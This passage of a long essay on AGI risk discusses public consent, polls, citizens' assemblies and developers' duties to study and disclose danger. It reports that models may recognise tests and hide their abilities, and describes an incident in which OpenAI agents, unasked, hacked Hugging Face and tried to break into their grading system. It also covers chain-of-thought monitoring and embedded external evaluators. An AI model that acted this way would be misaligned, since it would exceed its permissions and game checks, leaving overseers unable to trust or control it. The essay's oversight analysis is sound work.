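The 1974 moratorium is the most encouraging precedent for a pause, but it asked fairly little of the biologists. They mostly worked at universities, and waiting delayed their research by some months. They also depended on public grants, so the government could enforce its rules by withholding money. In 2011, two research groups made a flu virus more transmissible, and Rees told Carroll that the US government then denied federal funding to such experiments for several years. AI companies have private investors and could lose billions by waiting, so a government would need stronger powers to stop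 them.

Posner argued that the Brookhaven experiments mainly satisfied scientific curiosity, so even a slight risk of global catastrophe was a compelling reason to stop paying for them. AGI developers can promise far more, including a possible cure for cancer, but a larger benefit gives no reason to leave the people at risk out of the decision.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the science. Häggström likens OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to the 1946 paper. OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for more research. Better calculations, however, could settle the physicists' question. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory showed that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. AI developers have no equation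 for predicting whether a more capable model will stay under control.

### Why a clean record proves little

These cases are better evidence of how people were consulted than of how dangerous the decisions were. People in Cambridge could see afterwards how their decision had turned out, but if the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere in 1945, nobody would have survived to record the failure. Anyone who looks back on the extinction risks humanity has taken will therefore find that it survived all of them, whether the risks were tiny or enormous.

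Some people would still count survival as evidence that the risk was low, just as a man who pulls the trigger and lives may start to suspect that the gun was empty, but it is weak evidence after so few gambles. Humanity would survive four independent gambles with a 10% chance of extinction each about 66% of the time. The Moon's survival is better evidence, because people could probably have lived to notice its absence. But Kent points out that if the risk had been as high as the Brookhaven reviewers' bound, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of lasting until now.

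Experts who carry out risk studies can also be wrong about which failures to study. Johnson describes how NASA assessed Cassini, a spacecraft carrying plutonium that would fly close to the Earth in August 1999. NASA estimated that an accident on that pass could cause about 5,000 deaths, and it put the chance that a software error would send Cassini off course at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely, but within weeks NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

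## What people say when asked, and whether humanity can be consulted

The residents on the Cambridge board spent months questioning scientists before answering. Most of the evidence about public opinion on AGI comes from polls, which people answer in a few minutes, often without having thought much about it. Polls can't authorise anything, but they give some idea of what people would say if asked properly.

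### What Americans tell pollsters

The most detailed poll on whether to build superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The pollsters described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and told respondents that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

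The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of people surveyed said superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, with only 5% choosing "as quickly as possible". People were slightly less cautious about "expert-level" AI, which is close to AGI, and 57% wanted it never developed or not until it was safe.

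These figures support a delay much more strongly than a permanent ban. Only 30% said that nobody should ever build superhuman AI, so about 34% would accept it if it were shown to be safe. Together with the 16% who would go ahead anyway, they make up about half the public. Lovely's prediction that people would refuse AGI if they had the chance is probably right if it were built now, but people may accept AGI that can be built safely.

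Polls from 2026 also show that most Americans want more caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on the speed of AI development. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered safety standards, and *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll about a pause. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked a more general moral question in its survey.

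| Poll of Americans | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never or only once safe; 16% normally or as quickly as possible |
| AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down? | 86% support |
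| Wall Street Journal, cited by Austin, 2026 | A pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place? | 63% support |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026 | Would it be wrong to create AI, whatever the benefits? | 49.5% disagree |

Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (October 2026) that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. According to the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

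The AP-NORC poll also bears on the argument from competition. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. American officials who race on the public's behalf put competition ahead of control, which is the reverse of the public's priorities.

### How much the wording matters

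Americans look much keener on AI in the Wisconsin result than in the other results, but the Wisconsin question doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. Someone who likes today's chatbots could easily give a favorable answer while wanting a ban on superintelligence.

People also tend to agree with sensible-sounding policies when pollsters offer them one at a time. In the 2025 survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. Those two are compatible if the pause comes first. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both, which is harder to explain.

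Different groups can respond very differently to the same statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares three groups' responses to the 2023 declaration that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. About 70% of US voters agreed in 2023, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, and 93% of the people who came to the Harvard event agreed before it started.

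Differences in question wording also make it hard to measure changes over time. In March 2025, 37% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Worry has probably grown, but it is easier to be concerned about a "potential threat" than about the end of the human race.

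Most people worry more about other risks from AI than about extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job.

Caution also doesn't seem to come from ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do, and 79% of high scorers thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. However, self-described experts and people who used AI every day were more open than average to unrestricted development.

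### Beyond the United States

Pollsters in other countries have mostly asked about AI in daily life, so their results are weak evidence of whether people in China or India want anyone to build superintelligence. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found none where people were mainly excited about AI. New Space Economy reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans. But according to Futurism, only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with about half of people in Japan and Germany. Concern in India may be low only because many people haven't heard the warnings. That explanation works less well for South Korea, which is rich and highly connected.

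Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows hope and anxiety about AI rising together. Worldwide, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who felt nervous about them rose to 52%. More than 80% of respondents in China expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, but that figure doesn't show whether they welcomed the change.

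In 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil but not China. Asked about their main worries for the coming five years, slightly more than a third of them included AI development, which put it ahead of immigration, as Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern*.

People can fear AI and still support its use. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about military AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive, contrary to what the researchers expected. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous also think it is powerful, and want their own side to have it.

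### What would count as "strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories from across the political spectrum, including Susan Rice, a Democrat and former national security adviser.

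The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that putting the statement into practice would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. He also couldn't see how safety research could continue if nobody was allowed to build what it needed to study. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reports Max Tegmark's reply that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of making the demand, but someone would eventually have to define "buy-in".

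The organisers used a poll to show that buy-in was missing. Hardin wrote in the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that superintelligence "sorely lacks" buy-in. A poll can show this, since a public that mostly says no clearly hasn't bought in. But a majority saying yes wouldn't prove buy-in, because those people might never have heard the developers' own warnings, or might be repeating an advertisement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls hearing people there say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that the public would let them build it.

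Convincing evidence of buy-in would have to show support among people who knew the risk estimates, and that support would have to hold across several polls with different wording and sponsors. It would also have to come from many countries, since Americans can't buy in on behalf of Kenyans. Someone would have to set the threshold for "strong" support in advance, because otherwise companies would call 51% strong and campaigners would insist on 90%. Two-thirds might be a reasonable starting point, since many countries require that share of legislators to change the constitution.

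A commenter on Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology had ever met such conditions. Probably none has, but technologies like the printing press and the car posed no risk of killing everyone.

### What the companies have asked

AI companies have consulted many people about questions other than whether to build AGI. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes several examples. Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write in 2023, and found it less biased in some areas than its standard model. In 2025 the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and later held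 two smaller forums on generative AI.

These exercises show that companies can question people across the world quickly. But they asked how AI should behave or what people wanted from it, and Lovely complains that nobody asked whether to build it. Anthropic's 81,000 respondents were all customers, so the interviews missed everyone who bears the risk without using Claude. When Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026, it relied on a small internal team, some outside experts and the model itself.

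An AI company controls whether it trains its next model, and it could ask people what level of risk should make it stop. It could fairly decline to hold a referendum on AGI itself, because it controls how its own model behaves but can't decide for the world whether AGI should exist. In November 2026, Lovely asked Amodei whether any public would allow recursive self-improvement if it could decide through a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit. Anthropic could pay for a poll on that question now.

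### A citizens' assembly for the world

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence and discuss it before they decide.

The assembly's members would represent the diversity of humanity, and choosing them by lottery would make it hard for a company or government to fill it with allies. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, had already argued for random selection. They cited village assemblies in India and public meetings in East Africa as evidence that ordinary people outside the West also take part in making policy.

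The assembly would be independent of the laboratories and national governments, since both are taking part in the race. Someone would still have to convene it and pay for it. In an earlier plan for a worldwide deliberation, Landemore suggested the United Nations, where the United States and China have a great deal of influence.

Members of a citizens' assembly, drawn by lot, could decide how much danger is acceptable and what evidence a laboratory must produce before going further, though they couldn't inspect a model. Xiyue (2026) adds in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

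Landemore and Tang see the race as a stag hunt, in which each party does best by cooperating if the others do too, so they don't think a world regulator has to force anyone to slow down. Landemore compared the authority of a global AI constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments that flout it damage their reputations. A constitution with that kind of authority would be consultation rather than authorisation, unless governments agreed beforehand to be bound by it. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once proposed a worldwide assembly with more direct power. It would have joined or replaced the appointed members of an AI company's board, but it would have had no power over that company's rivals.

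Neither Beijing nor Washington would put much trust in evaluators invited by the other side's companies. Both might trust an assembly that included their own citizens, if it appointed inspectors from several countries and published their findings. But inspectors can only report on the laboratories that admit them, so a government that suspected its rival of running a secret military project would still be afraid. An assembly could therefore help reassure two governments that both wanted to slow down, but it couldn't do much about a government that wanted to build AGI first.

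### The 2021 trial run

A global assembly has met before, in 2021. Organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places. Local groups recruited candidates in each place, and a second lottery chose one person from each so that the members roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and views on climate change. The members met online for 68 hours over about eleven weeks, many with local hosts interpreting for them. They wrote a declaration on the climate and ecological crisis, in which they called for, among other measures, making severe environmental destruction a crime.

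The assembly showed that people from very different countries can deliberate together at short notice and agree on a text. But it had almost no effect on the climate summit in Glasgow that autumn. The negotiators hadn't asked for its advice or promised to respond to it, and the summit ended while the assembly was still meeting.

President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's convention on the climate "without filter". Its 150 members produced 149 proposals over seven weekends, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that more than 60% have now been implemented in policy. But the members later rated the government's response at about three out of ten. An AI company that convened an assembly would face the same temptation to keep the easy recommendations and water down the rest.

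Advocates are now trying to make such assemblies permanent. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) described a new global assembly that would begin with climate. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance.

### Six objections

Many people know too little about AI to judge the technical evidence. But experts could estimate the risk and let the public decide how much to accept, much as Rees proposed for colliders. The Cambridge board managed a similar task.

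Manipulation is a more serious worry, because the companies have the money and the platforms. Landemore's fastest option is an online consultation through the companies' chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Landemore admits that the models aren't neutral and cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 of them with people in 88 countries and found some more secular or individualist than any society. A chatbot with such views could distort people's answers when summarising them. Having several models check one another would help, but the same few companies would control them all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* points out that AI laboratories also fund research inspired by citizens' assemblies. It would be safer to let independent organisers run the process, with critics and supporters of AGI choosing equal numbers of witnesses.

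Consulting the public can take less than a year, though some people say there is no time for it. A global assembly took eleven weeks in 2021 and the Cambridge board took about seven months, while companies have been working towards AGI for more than a decade. If AGI is only a year away, a rushed consultation would still be better than none.

In unfree countries, people may be afraid to answer honestly. Organisers of a consultation could keep answers anonymous, publish results country by country and say where they doubt that people spoke freely. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, since frightened people may not believe the promise of anonymity. Organisers also shouldn't count silence as agreement.

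Nobody can consult future generations. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to imagine living in 2060 and to argue on behalf of the people of that time. A citizens' assembly on AGI could give some members the same job. They might not all argue for caution, since people in 2060 would also want the cures AGI might bring. Their guesses aren't consent from future generations, but being unable to consult those generations doesn't justify ignoring people alive today.

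Finally, a majority could accept a risk that a minority finds intolerable. If 60% of the world voted to go ahead, more than three billion people would face a danger they had voted against. A higher threshold would reduce that number, but only giving everyone a veto would bring it to zero. Outvoted people would still have a complaint, though a weaker one than they have now, when a few thousand people at AI companies are imposing the risk on everyone else. A vote against AGI would also override a minority, including dying people who would have taken the gamble.

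### A minimal honest consultation

Nobody needs to interview eight billion people. The accuracy of a random sample depends mostly on its own size, and hardly at all on the size of the population:

margin of error ≈ 1 ÷ √n

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people is accurate to within about three percentage points, whether the country is as small as Iceland or as large as India. Gallup plans to include questions about AI in its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, and is checking whether people who have never used AI can give meaningful answers. An AI developer could pay to add a few more questions to the poll.

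Poll questions would have to include whether to build AGI at all, with "never" and "not yet" among the answers. Respondents would need to hear the developers' own estimates of the risk, the sceptics' estimates and the benefits they might miss without AGI. Then they could say what chance of everyone dying, if any, they would accept for those benefits. Pollsters with no stake in the answer should write the questions and test different wordings.

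A smaller group, chosen by lottery from many countries, should then spend several weeks on the same questions, to show whether opinions change with more information. The organisers should publish the results in full, including the reasons of those who disagreed.

Before a public consultation began, the developer would have to say which answers would change its plans. It might promise not to train a more capable model if most people said "not yet", or to explain in public why it was going ahead regardless. If the developer couldn't name any answer that would make it stop, it would be collecting people's opinions without giving them a say in the decision.

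## The duty to study the risk and let others check

An honest consultation would have to tell people how dangerous AGI is, and AI companies hold much of the evidence. Their staff see how a model behaves in training and first use, often months before outsiders can. People who disagree about whether developers need permission might still agree that developers must investigate the danger and let others check their findings.

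### Why creating a danger brings a duty to investigate it

A demolition firm has to check that a building is empty before blowing it up. If it doesn't check and nobody happens to be inside, it has still been careless with people's lives. Due care requires anyone who endangers others to find out how great the danger is and what would reduce it. AGI developers have to keep doing this, because each new model may be dangerous in ways the last one wasn't.

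A separate argument is that people can't consent to a risk they haven't heard about. A parliament that approved AGI without any idea how large the risk was would have authorised very little. People can knowingly accept uncertainty, as the first volunteers to take a new drug do, but by then the company has normally tested the drug on animals and told the volunteers what it found. They haven't agreed to dangers that the company could have discovered but chose not to look for.

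Developers who have already gone ahead without permission may also owe the public repair. They couldn't compensate anyone for extinction, but they can help people decide what happens next by sharing what they learned while exposing them to the risk. A company that stopped developing AGI would still owe this. Stopping might be a more obvious form of repair, so research can be only part of it.

Someone who thinks developers never needed permission can reject the arguments from consent and repair, but not the argument from due care. That argument assumes only that the danger might be real and that it falls on other people. Thomson, who doubts that people have a right against every risk, could accept it. So could someone who only adds up expected benefits and harms, because research may show that another option is better. The duty is hardest to deny for a developer that claims to be safer than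 its rivals, since it can't know that without studying its own models.

### What the duty asks for

The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Research that cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, that research would be worth $80 billion. Nobody knows how much a given programme would reduce the risk, and researchers take time to train. But a developer that puts the risk at 10% can hardly argue that studying it costs too much.

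Developers should also publish what they find, including results that embarrass them or might delay a launch. A drug company that published only its successful trials would mislead doctors even if every published trial was accurate. Some findings would help hackers or terrorists, which is a good reason to first tell only the people who can fix the problem. If a danger is specific enough to prepare for, developers should directly warn the people it threatens, because few of them will read a technical report.

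Employees are often the first to notice a problem, so they need to be able to report it without losing their jobs. Because every company has an interest in finding its own product safe, outsiders also need enough access to discover what the company may have missed or withheld.

### What companies spend

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and more than 20 other researchers wrote in *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

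OpenAI had made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. Because the pledge covered only existing computing power, it would have shrunk to 2% of the total once OpenAI had ten times as much. Even so, according to press reports, the team never got its share, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. Fortune (2024) quoted one of them, Jan Leike, as saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and reported that around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by that August. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that the company later dissolved another team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups. This makes the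 safety work harder for outsiders to measure, though it needn't mean that less is being done.

The leading companies don't publish safety budgets that anyone could check against the one-third target. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks, but gives no number. Figures for independent groups are easier to find. The *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, estimated that 11 leading American safety organisations would together spend about $133 million in 2025. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026 (METR (2025)).

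Companies could also meet a spending target by counting much of their ordinary product work as safety research, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A better measure might be how much money and computing power goes to people who are free to report that a model is too dangerous to use.

### Why passing tests doesn't prove a model safe

Companies rely heavily on pre-release tests to judge whether a model is dangerous. Häggström argued in August 2025 that these tests can't establish safety, for three reasons. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after release, and users tend to keep discovering new abilities for months. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that the model won't deceive them. Testing can also be dangerous. For example, OpenAI's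 first testing framework covered persuasion, and a dangerously persuasive model might manipulate the staff testing it.

Even with an honest model, testers would need an enormous number of tests. If a model passes n independent tests without failing once, they can be 95% confident only that

failure rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million tasks would take about three million tests, all typical of real use. A model that met this standard could still fail almost a thousand times in its next billion tasks.

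Testing can't show that a model is safe, but a failed test reveals a real problem and can show that the model is dangerous. Häggström therefore goes too far when he calls the whole procedure circular and, strictly speaking, useless.

Some of these problems have since got worse. Developers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The following month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

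Testers have also begun to examine more than the finished model. In an incident that became known in summer 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to break into the system grading their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, now plans to check what OpenAI's models have done during ordinary internal use, where a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test is more likely to misbehave.

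### Outsiders inside the companies

The Hugging Face incident was one of Amodei's two main reasons for proposing embedded evaluators in September 2026. These are outside assessors who have ongoing access to a company's systems and staff, much as an employee does. They would report incidents, examine how the company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

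METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, but kept the right to require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). METR had begun other work there in August, which lasted eleven weeks. It interviewed about fifteen staff and took no payment from Anthropic (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR concluded that on well-specified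 tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason. But the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but still doesn't let people check the evidence themselves. A government body or a panel of scientists from several countries could read the full version without publishing it.

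METR's access showed that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

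OpenAI has been slower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a larger project to study whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.

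| Assessor | Team and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't pre-approved |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

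The restriction on Transluce matters because the most worrying models may be the ones OpenAI hasn't released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings, but the public won't. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that its access was too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

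Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, though the assessors are at least free to say publicly how the limits affected their conclusions, so readers will be able to tell whether OpenAI's restrictions left a result incomplete.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, less than a month after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three told the press that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). According to the Associated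 Press, OpenAI called it a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues answered each allegation. They denied leaking a story to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contacts while the company was still developing them. They said Balesni had discussed limits on such models with people outside the company, but only after removing sensitive details and believing that senior managers supported the work. Wang, they wrote, had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal when it was no longer needed. They added that Wang had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

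Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what OpenAI's investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an investigator. A company with dangerous technology needs to keep secrets, but if employees don't know which conversations could get them fired, they will probably avoid useful ones too. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals.

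Such fears at OpenAI aren't new. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. California's 2025 law protects safety staff at frontier developers who tell managers or the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators, the people it was Korbak's job to talk to.

### Could safety work make things worse?

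Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer a philosophical argument against the whole enterprise. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk while still four feet up. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. They think AI safety may be like the chalk:

1. AI will fail badly at some point, where a bad failure kills at least 10,000 people.
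2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. So safety work makes things worse on average, and people shouldn't do it.

Optimists can argue that failure is not certain, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The three philosophers reply that safety depends on fallible people and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. Others would instead limit the harm after a failure, for instance by stockpiling medicines. The philosophers do not object to such ordinary measures but doubt that they would be enough in a final catastrophe.

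A better objection is that the argument looks only at the first failure. Suppose that without safety work, AI is certain to fail early and kill 10,000 people. With safety work, there is a 50% chance that it fails later and kills a million people, and otherwise it never fails. Counting only the first failure, safety work raises expected deaths from 10,000 to 500,000. But if developers would carry on after the early disaster, and a later one would kill a million people anyway, 1,010,000 people would die without safety work.

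Cappelen and colleagues see this problem. In one of their examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village means that the first attack to succeed is a bigger one, but saving it is clearly right if the other attacks will happen regardless. They answer that nobody can be sure of this with AI, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent the later ones. So the argument depends on whether a small disaster would make developers stop, and whether something less than a disaster would too. The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody, yet it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. Anyone who skipped safety work in the hope of a useful disaster would also be sacrificing thousands of people, without asking them, to warn the rest.

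The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of safety work. Chalk helps the climber carry on, but a friend who inspects the rock may tell her to come down. Similarly, research that measures the danger and publishes unwelcome results can give people a reason to stop. The philosophers themselves mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible lesson.

### When research becomes a licence to proceed

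Cappelen and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that seemingly safe AI will attract more money, which could bring a catastrophe sooner. A company can cite its safety team, published papers and visiting assessors as proof that it is responsible, without changing the model it planned to build. Its employees may feel better about working there, and legislators may see less need to act.

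Research is a licence of this kind if no result could change the plan. As with a consultation, a developer should therefore say in advance what would make it stop. Someone else should judge whether it has reached that point, because the developer could miss it. For example, if METR is right in the disagreement over Anthropic's early warning threshold, the company may have passed that threshold without realising it.

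Developers can also argue that they need stronger models to study the dangers of stronger models, and this is partly true. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. But the same reasoning could justify every future model, since there will always be something to learn from the next one. Amodei also calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and if they are, researchers can learn a great deal more before anyone needs to build a stronger one.

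Even excellent research on the risk wouldn't give developers permission to impose it. A doctor who secretly tested a drug on patients couldn't defend the trial by showing that it was carefully run.

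## The duty to build the means to slow, stop and decide

A worldwide consultation on AGI is pointless if nobody can act on the answer. If an AI company ran an honest one and most people answered "not yet", the company could stop its own work, but its rivals could carry on. No US law gives a regulator clear power to order them to stop training, and the US government could not be certain whether a laboratory in China had stopped.

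Those who create the risk have a further duty to help society become able to govern it. The main argument for this duty is that a developer that says its rivals would build AGI anyway is relying on the lack of any institution that could stop them, so it can hardly be indifferent to whether one exists. The developer also makes the problem worse by moving fast, which leaves legislators less time to respond.

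Companies can pay for a regulator without running it, so they can help even if governments should build regulators and companies would build weak ones. American nuclear operators pay most of their regulator's budget through legally required fees, and industry fees cover nearly half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget. AI developers could also share what they know about checking a training run, and support laws that would bind them.

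### What it takes to say no

To enforce a "not yet", officials would first need to know which companies were close to building AGI and what their unreleased models could do. At present, most of this information comes from the companies themselves. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

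Officials would also need technical ways to verify what a company tells them. Training a frontier model requires a huge number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could compare a company's records with its chip deliveries and power use. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips can switch between answering customers' questions and running experiments for the next model.

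Someone would then need legal power to halt the work, including training and internal use. Rival companies and countries would have to agree to stop too, or the halt would only change who was leading. The public would also need time to decide, so the other arrangements must be in place before the dangerous model is ready.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

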